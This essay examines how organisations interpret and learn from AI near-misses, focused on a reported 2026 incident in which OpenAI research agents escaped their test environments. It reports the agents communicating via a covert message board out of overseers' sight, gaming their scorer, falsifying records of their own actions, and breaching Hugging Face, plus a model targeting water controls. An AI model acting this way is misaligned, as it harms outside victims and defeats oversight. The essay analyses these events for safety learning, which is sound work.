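# Whether stakeholders learn from AI near-misses when admitting foreseeability is costly

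## What a near-miss is, and what would count as learning from one

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through chance or a late catch. For example, two airliners pass too close but land safely, or a nurse spots the wrong dose before giving it. Hospitals, airlines and power plants collect reports of such events. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) describes them as inexpensive chances to learn what can go wrong. AI systems now produce near-misses too, and the people who build, fund and govern those systems have to decide how to interpret each one.

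In May 2026 the security firm Dragos described a break-in at Mexico's third-largest municipal water utility, in which the attackers had left most of the technical work to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The attackers had not set out to touch the systems that control the water supply, but Claude identified those systems, rated them a "crown jewel asset" and drew up a way in. The attempt failed. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, the press and the government barely reacted.

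This can be read as good news, because the controls stayed out of reach, or as bad news, because a model searched for a city's water controls without being asked. Anthropic could blame the criminals, and the utility could blame the model. Neither has much reason to add that a sensible person would have foreseen the incident. That admission would be the most useful one to other water companies, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it too. Do people who could have expected a failure say so, and change what they do, when saying so could hurt them?

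### Near-misses, precursors and moderate accidents

The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near-miss as an almost complete progression of events that would have ended in an accident if one more event had occurred. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define it as an event that has a "nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" but escapes it by chance. Under both definitions, the risk beforehand makes the event a near-miss, even though it ended harmlessly. Late catches are harder to classify. The system worked if a safeguard stopped an error where its designers meant it to, but the event is a near-miss if the last of several safeguards stopped an error that should have been caught earlier.

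A precursor is an earlier, smaller event with the same cause as a later accident. Some industries use the word more loosely. The National Academy of Engineering let it cover any condition or event that leads up to an accident, including earthquakes, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves it for events above a set severity. A near-miss can turn out to be a precursor. Near-misses came before the Concorde crash, the Paddington rail crash in London and the Morton Salt chemical explosion, and involved some of the same steps. People can recognise a near-miss on the day, but they can be sure it was a precursor only after the accident. By then hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes the earlier event look like an obvious sign.

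A moderate accident does real but limited harm and points to something worse. One example is the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Booth (2026) observed in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more damage. How close the breach came to that can only be estimated, because it did not happen in either setting.

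Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" events, while the EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident". According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also requires harm for an "incident" but has a separate "hazard" category for events that could plausibly lead to one. Taken by itself, the failed attempt to reach the Mexican water controls would be an incident in the database, a hazard to the OECD and not a serious incident under the AI Act.

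### Foreseeable in conversation, foreseeable in court

People say "you could have seen that coming" both when somebody did see it coming and when it merely looks obvious now. A stricter test is whether a reasonably careful person, using only the information available beforehand, would have expected this kind of harm, such as an AI model breaking into an outside company. That person need not have predicted the exact route the model took.

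Courts in common-law countries ask nearly the same question in negligence cases, but their answer helps decide who pays. A harm that nobody thought of can still be foreseeable in law if the defendant ought to have thought of it. The threshold for foreseeability can also be low when the harm is grave and easy to prevent.

Whether a court finds an accident foreseeable can depend on what the parties choose to prove, and sometimes even the victim has a reason not to prove foreseeability. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour, sparks from welders set it alight, and a wharf burned. When the wharf's owner sued, the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's charterer was not liable because it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued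 separately and won in 1966, on evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk. Lord Reid, who gave the judgment in the second case, explained why the wharf's owner might have avoided that argument. If the ship's engineers could have foreseen a fire, so could the wharf's own manager, and contributory negligence would then have defeated the claim.

Written warnings can become evidence in court. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI employees had raised security alarms months before the July breach. The AI critic Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit.

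### Who gains and who loses by admitting it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have the most to lose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported new lawsuits over loss of control of AI in the same month that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Those investors stand to lose from any admission that supports a lawsuit. They also stand to lose from a larger accident later, but a buyer who plans to sell soon may care only about the admission.

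However, candour can also benefit a company. Kate Klonick, writing in Lawfare in July 2026, pointed out that OpenAI's account of the breach also worked as a "product demo". She is right, but it matters what the company admits. Saying that its model turned out to be astonishingly capable flatters the company, while saying that it had reason to expect the breach and went ahead does not. A company can therefore be open about the danger of its product without admitting anything about what it foresaw.

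Admitting that a near-miss was foreseeable helps an engineer who warned in writing and hurts the manager who overruled the warning, though both may own shares. Regulators and legislators gain a case for new powers, but they also face the awkward question of why they had not already acted. In August 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI citing internal "red flags" that had come before the breach. Digital Spirits responded that the officials also had enough public information to know of the risk.

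Members of the public face no lawsuit, but they have a comfortable view of the world to protect. After the breach, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected the dismissals its columnist had received: the breach was a marketing stunt, software has no intentions, the models were only imitating hacker stories. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) described a "told-you-so moment" for them. People who have predicted trouble for years gain standing when a failure looks foreseeable, so their claims that it was foreseeable also need checking against what they wrote before the event and how specific it was.

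### A test of learning

Given those incentives, a statement of regret is weak evidence that anyone has learned. A safety update, in the sense that matters here, is a change in belief and practice that lowers the chance of recurrence and that an outsider can check. Five conditions make that testable:

1. The speaker names a cause within their own control.
2. The speaker acknowledges earlier signs.
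3. Something costly changes.
4. An outsider can check the change.
5. The change outlasts public attention.

Requiring a speaker to name a controllable cause rules out self-exculpating accounts, which put the cause outside the speaker's control or knowledge. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, saw such an account in the talk of OpenAI's models going rogue. He paraphrased it for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". An honest speaker will fail this condition when the cause really was outside their control or knowledge. That should be rare with AI systems, because the developer nearly always decided what access to grant the system and how closely to watch it.

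The condition about earlier signs needs care because of hindsight bias, since after any accident an investigator can find something in the files that looks like a warning. A sign counts if it stood out at the time, meaning that someone raised it, logged it, or could have matched it to a known case.

Cheap fixes can work well, but an organisation that has learned nothing will also make them, so only an expensive change distinguishes an organisation that has learned from one that hasn't. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a catalogue of responses to AI incidents, includes both kinds of change. Microsoft revoked an access token and completed an internal investigation after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. After a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI announced that it had recruited more safety engineers and two new managers, one for trust and safety and one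 for content policy. The hires cost more and so are better evidence of learning, though the announcement doesn't show what the new staff had the power to stop.

An invented case shows how a company can meet some of the conditions and fail others. The company sells an electricity network an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that carries out a task over many steps, to schedule maintenance. One night the agent switches off a line that feeds a hospital. The hospital's generator starts, an engineer restores the line eleven minutes later, and no patient is harmed. The company says publicly that it had let the agent operate switches without human approval, which is a cause within its control. It now requires approval for every switching order, and loses a customer who finds this too slow. But the company also calls the event unprecedented, although its support log contains two complaints from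 the spring about switching orders outside the agent's plan. It lets nobody outside the company inspect the approval records. Nine months later, when public attention has faded, it limits the approval requirement to the largest lines without announcing the change.

A journalist writing in the first week would have praised this response with good reason, because it met the two conditions that anyone could see. On legal advice, companies often do the reverse. They settle, admit nothing, and install a permanent approval step under an outside auditor. This protects their own customers better than the candid response did, but it helps other developers much less, because they never find out what went wrong.

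### The dispute over warning shots

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is a limited incident that people expect to alert the world to a larger danger. The hope is that such an incident will bring the regulation that argument alone has not. Political scientists have an older and broader term, "focusing event", for an event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, reported that some security experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979. Within a day of OpenAI disclosing the incident, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was demanding mandatory independent testing and disclosure of incidents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the more modest claim that one incident might not be enough, but several in a row were showing regulators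 a trend. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who prefers to can see a minor bug. Gwern also expects early attempts at deception or escape to look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child's threats. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and the public turned it into a joke. Some people likewise took each Cold War near-miss as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

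Gwern's argument is persuasive about the phrase "warning shot" but less so about near-misses in general. Calling something a warning shot is circular because it depends on who felt warned, but whether it was a near-miss depends on the risk beforehand, which people can at least debate with evidence.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know it would confirm that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a firmware update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on. Her own warning was ChatGPT, which led her to quit her job in another field, but she credits her years of thinking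 beforehand more than the event.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the right kind of event will come at all. They reason that an AI capable of killing everyone would not fail visibly first, so any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system and invite the wrong lesson. Developers might say, for example, that the answer is a smarter model. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity handles shocks badly. COVID did not end risky research on making viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory origin. The September 11 attacks did lead to an enormous response that was costly, public and lasting, but it was the invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks and which some officials already wanted.

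*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an economic version of the doubt, using a game-theory model of a race between AI developers. In the model, a catastrophe hurts every developer equally, whoever causes it, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the damage lowers the value of winning and of losing by the same amount. The advantage of moving first stays the same. The race slows only if the payoffs change, for example through liability that falls on the developer at fault. This result depends on the damage being shared and the winner taking nearly everything. In a smaller incident, one company bears much of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, so the effects on winning and losing no longer cancel out.

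Those who still see value in warning shots reply that ambiguity is a reason to prepare. Developers replace their models often, and the models are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so partial failures before any catastrophe now seem more likely than early theorists assumed. If the reaction to such a failure could go either way, it is better to settle which events would count and what should follow before anyone knows whose interests the answer will hurt. Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this but object to people who wait for a warning shot before acting. One risk of this approach is that researchers who need a warning shot may be tempted to exaggerate one.

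Advance commitments also need someone to enforce them. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July breach, Platformer asked whether the model responsible had reached that level, and the company did not respond.

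## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026: earlier signs and later admissions

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before its models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI, the company with the most to lose, published on 26 August.

### What staff saw in May and June

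The models were working as AI agents, each on its own task in a closed computer environment. OpenAI had not meant them to contact one another, and it had cut many of them off from the internet. On 8 May it accidentally gave one agent a training task that required online files the agent had no permitted way to open. The agent tried to get out of its environment and failed. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note in a shared internal system asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI now calls a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and a few had used other people's Hugging Face accounts.

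OpenAI reconstructed most of this after the breach, so it looks alarming partly because of hindsight. But around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They also recognised that the agents were using the shared system as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

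OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A charitable guess is that hacking looked normal during an ExploitGym run because the test asks models to hack things. But the responders had already seen the agents probing OpenAI's own network, which the test did not ask for.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the shared system, and it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the system. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with the known route closed, and told the software's maker about the flaw. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

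The outage was a near-miss, and it proved to be a precursor of the breach a week later.

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board and did not understand why communication between the agents mattered. But OpenAI's on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it about six weeks earlier. The leaders treated the outage as a software flaw and fixed the flaw. If they had known what their colleagues knew, they would have had reason to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out and whether closing one would stop them. Early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board.

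### The breach and the discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took some private data and source code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had got back onto the internet. This time the responders stopped the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this exchange was how OpenAI found out that it was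 responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI made a public statement two days after the alert, which is fast, and as Booth pointed out, no law required it to disclose the incident. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in their evidence. They would probably have worked out the rest without OpenAI's help.

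### How the public account grew

The Record noted that OpenAI did not say in its first statement what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". On 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

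On the same day Booth quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but other evidence supports parts of the account. The employee also said that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default, and in August the company confirmed that its monitors had not been running on these tests. On 20 July, a day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI had announced that it had shut down a different internal model because it had escaped its closed environment. Anthropic had disclosed a similar escape in April. The breach was unprecedented in its scale and in having an outside victim, but OpenAI already knew that its models could escape.

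ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack on 27 July, and OpenAI updated its own statement a day later. Fortune contrasted the two in its headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI researchers traced the events back to May and described how agents had compromised the company's own systems first. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as new.

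OpenAI's slowness in releasing the facts has an innocent explanation, but only for the facts it had to reconstruct. The agents had left more than a million entries on the message board, and a company that guesses early may have to retract its guesses. The staff who responded on 27 June, however, knew at the time what they had found and what they had advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) brought the early warnings into the headlines on 26 August, five weeks after the company's first statement.

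### What OpenAI concedes about the early signs

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary published the same day, it writes that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of fault, since "could have" means just that an earlier response was possible. In the summary, OpenAI also concedes that weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings contributed to the incident.

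The summary is less candid elsewhere. It mentions the team that noticed something in late May but omits the 27 June alert and the advice to carry on. The table of key events at the end of the technical report omits them too, although it times many of the agents' actions to the minute. The decision appears only in the body of the report, in three sentences.

The phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" is fair for the agents' first notes in May, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have read at the time, but not for 27 June, when staff investigated an alert, understood much of what was happening and made a decision.

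### How OpenAI explains the cause

OpenAI attributes its models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their intended work.

In the same report, though, OpenAI says that the underlying behavior is old and that all current frontier models show it. Developers train models by rewarding success, and a model sometimes gets the reward without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's investigators also found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the incident, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained and copied the original, and received a high reward.

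Both descriptions can be true, since common ingredients can combine in an unusual way. But the ingredients were not hidden from OpenAI:

- **Impossible tasks:** Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- **Persistence:** OpenAI considers persistence valuable, and it had let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' models can.
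- **Messages between agents:** Staff had noticed the message board in late May and again in late June.

Between 26 June and 4 July, agents working on ExploitGym had already used the message board to help them take over an internal system. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff collectively knew that some agents had reached the internet, and they knew enough to expect that agents would try to get out again. It is less clear that they should have expected a break-in on this scale at another company. No single person seems to have had all the facts, which is a reason to blame the company's organisation more than any individual.

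OpenAI's account of its safeguards is damaging because it shows that the company had left off the kinds of protections its customers normally get. These are filters, instructions and automatic reviewers that discourage or block dangerous actions, and OpenAI left them off to measure what the models could do at full strength. In its tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not been running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

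OpenAI presents this as reassurance, but a plaintiff could present it as proof that the company did not use an existing precaution. The claim about the monitors should also be given less weight, because OpenAI improved them after the breach by studying the kind of behaviour that had caused it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's immediate response was broad. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model.

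OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It tightened limits on research models' internet access and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluation.

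One new rule directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also centralising incident response under one protocol that sets out which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" the severity levels that would trigger escalation and the tool that would let responders halt a test across the whole company. The 30-minute rule still depends on people following it, though OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically.

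### The outside review

OpenAI also invited in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

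Nobody has publicly resolved a discrepancy between the review and OpenAI's report. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, apparently as small tests. The two statements may concern different logs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to ask about this.

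The terms of the review were narrow. Three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the reviewers examined came from 7 July or later. They could request data, but they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, although the reviewers could flag important cuts. They flagged one about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

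Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

The review's most serious limit was its choice of questions, which produced a detailed account of the agents but almost nothing about OpenAI's decisions. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed, and the answer was yes. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated, what it planned to fix and how the behaviour arose in training. The May events fell outside the date range. The 27 June alert fell inside it, but no question covered why staff had let the test continue.

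Still, OpenAI gave the reviewers more than it had to. It planned a two-day review, then invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The reviewers took no payment and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR has a higher standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, and the July reviewers could do neither.

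### What outsiders found in September

Three weeks after OpenAI's report, an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, showed that it was incomplete. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that he found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them as early as 13 May to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed that the agents seemed to be looking for a way in. They saw no sign that the agents had succeeded, or that this activity was part of the July breach.

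OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. It had reported that an agent used someone's Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but it had not described any probing of Hugging Face itself, the part that resembles the July breach.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the breach if it had caught this behaviour in May. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's staff caught related behaviour in late May and again on 27 June, and the tests continued. Better detection would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

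More incidents came to light the same month. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, reported that agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of the attack only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, described an incident that OpenAI knew about but kept quiet. OpenAI therefore appears to have failed in both monitoring and candour.

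### The five conditions applied

People disagree about whether OpenAI's response was unusually candid or a managed disclosure. The five conditions for a safety update help distinguish the two, because each condition depends on different evidence.

*The company names a cause within its own control.* OpenAI does so, admitting that it left safeguards off its internal tests, that its training rewarded some of the cheating, that staff escalated warnings badly, and that the incident "should never have occurred". To excuse itself completely, OpenAI would have blamed the models and the unknown flaws in another company's software. It does mention those flaws often, and the "rare and unexpected confluence" is a similar excuse, but its admissions are specific enough to outweigh these excuses.

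The charge of managed disclosure is strongest when applied to how OpenAI acknowledged earlier signs. The company published the late-May observation and the 27 June advice, although doing so probably carried legal risk. But it did so five weeks after its first statement, put the more awkward of the two where few readers would see it, and gave no reasons for the decision. Outsiders then found activity that its report had left out. OpenAI has been much more open about what its models did than about what its staff decided.

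OpenAI delayed its own research after the breach, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that it had slowed its frontier development. These changes are expensive for a company racing other developers. But OpenAI says it was also strengthening its safeguards because of the abilities of Astra, its next model, so it might have made some of these changes without the breach.

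OpenAI's response does badly on whether an outsider can check the change. The reviewers from METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine the fixes. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked key findings of the investigation, but it had been brought in to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The two bodies that OpenAI names as overseeing the work are a group of its own safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be independent of the managers, but it does not have to publish its findings.

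*Whether the change outlasts public attention.* The training pause was always temporary, and some research was already resuming in August. The monitoring and the 30-minute rule are supposed to be permanent, but outsiders can't tell from the August documents whether they were still in force at the end of the year. OpenAI could make this easy for outsiders to check, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing how many severe alerts its responders receive, how many lead to a pause, and how often someone overrules the rule.

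## Whether a near-miss is read as danger or as proof of safety

If OpenAI did publish those numbers, people would disagree about what they meant, as they could about any near-miss. Forty severe alerts in a year without a breach could mean that the company came close to disaster forty times, or that its safeguards worked forty times.

### One event, two calculations

Two honest observers can end up far apart after the same close call, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company runs a system that is either fragile or sound, and its engineer and manager both start the year thinking there is a 20% chance that it is fragile. In any year, a fragile system has a close call with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.05. This year there is a close call.

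The engineer updates her belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. This gives 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a fragile system and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a sound one. Her belief that the system is fragile therefore rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%.

The manager records the year as "no accident". The probability of a year without an accident is 0.90 for a fragile system and 0.99 for a sound one. Multiplying these by his prior probabilities of 0.20 for fragile and 0.80 for sound gives 0.18 and 0.792, so his belief that the system is fragile falls from 20% to about 18.5%.

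His arithmetic is correct, and 18.5% would be the right answer if he had known only that there was no accident. But he also knew about the close call, and his label grouped this year with years in which nothing happened.

| What happened in the year | Probability if fragile | Probability if sound | Belief afterwards that the system is fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | 0.10 | 0.01 | 71% |
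| A close call but no accident | 0.50 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.94 | 10% |
| "No accident" (a close call or nothing) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 18.5% |

With these numbers, a close call is as strong a sign of fragility as an accident, because a fragile system is ten times as likely as a sound one to produce either. After three such years in a row, the engineer would be more than 99% sure the system was fragile, while the manager's belief would have fallen to 16%.

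The engineer can go wrong too, if she underestimates how often sound systems have close calls. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.05, the close call would raise her estimate that the system is unsound only from 20% to 24%. People who disagree about a real near-miss may be disagreeing about this probability, which is hard to measure.

Airport data show why near-misses are hard to interpret. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data from four American airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta, 8 times at New York's JFK, 6 times at Minneapolis and 5 times at Memphis. Atlanta also had by far the most traffic, and Memphis had nearly four times Atlanta's rate per encounter between aircraft. We can't tell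 from the counts or the rates whether an airport with many close calls runs a greater risk or is better at moving aircraft close together. To find out, we would need to know whether a controller's instruction or luck ended each close call.

Organisations rarely have even this much data about their worst risks. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a tension between agreeing on an interpretation of a rare event and getting it right. With one or two close calls to go on, organisations can agree on an interpretation much more easily than they can find the correct one.

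### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Most people who hear about a near-miss judge it by how it ended, without calculating the risk. Judging a decision by its result in this way is called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to rate other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result should not have changed their ratings, but it did.

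The first of those experiments had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people, after publicly registering their plan. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the choice 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation had succeeded, a large effect in psychology. The bias was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

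The original effect was smaller, between 0.21 and 0.53. In the 1988 study, each student rated the same decision with both endings, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. This suggests an easy precaution for anyone reviewing a near-miss, which is to rate the decision as if it had ended badly and see whether the rating changes.

Near-misses end well, so outcome bias should lead people to praise the decisions behind them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss that avoided failure by luck, or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

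In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were sensibly treating each escape as evidence of low risk, but concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. People can therefore quote the official risk correctly and still act as if it had shrunk. If so, circulating accurate risk figures may not correct the effect.

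Tinsley and colleagues found that people who interpreted a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risk, while people who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The settings were a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The pattern held across groups with different levels of expertise in the hazard.

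Safety professionals call a near-miss "resilient" when it is read as proof of safety and "vulnerable" when it is read as a sign of danger. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* points out that these are mostly ways of seeing an event, not types of event. The organisation that had the near-miss usually writes the first public description, so it has the first chance to choose which reading the public sees. It can truthfully describe the same incident as "no customer data was lost" or "one more step would have exposed customer data".

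Much of the supporting evidence comes from the same researchers. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar effect on how people prepare for storms, as did *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015). In the 2015 experiment, people who read about an earlier near-miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or people who read about a near-miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near-miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

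A separate team found something similar among pilots. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reported that 142 pilots read fictional stories about colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments, and judged the close calls much as they judged the safe flights. Individuals also differ, and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that helps predict whether a person will see a near-miss as a sign of weakness or of strength.

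These participants were reading stories, and nobody's house or job was at stake. People with real responsibilities might be more careful, or they might have stronger reasons to feel reassured.

### The close calls that airlines learn from

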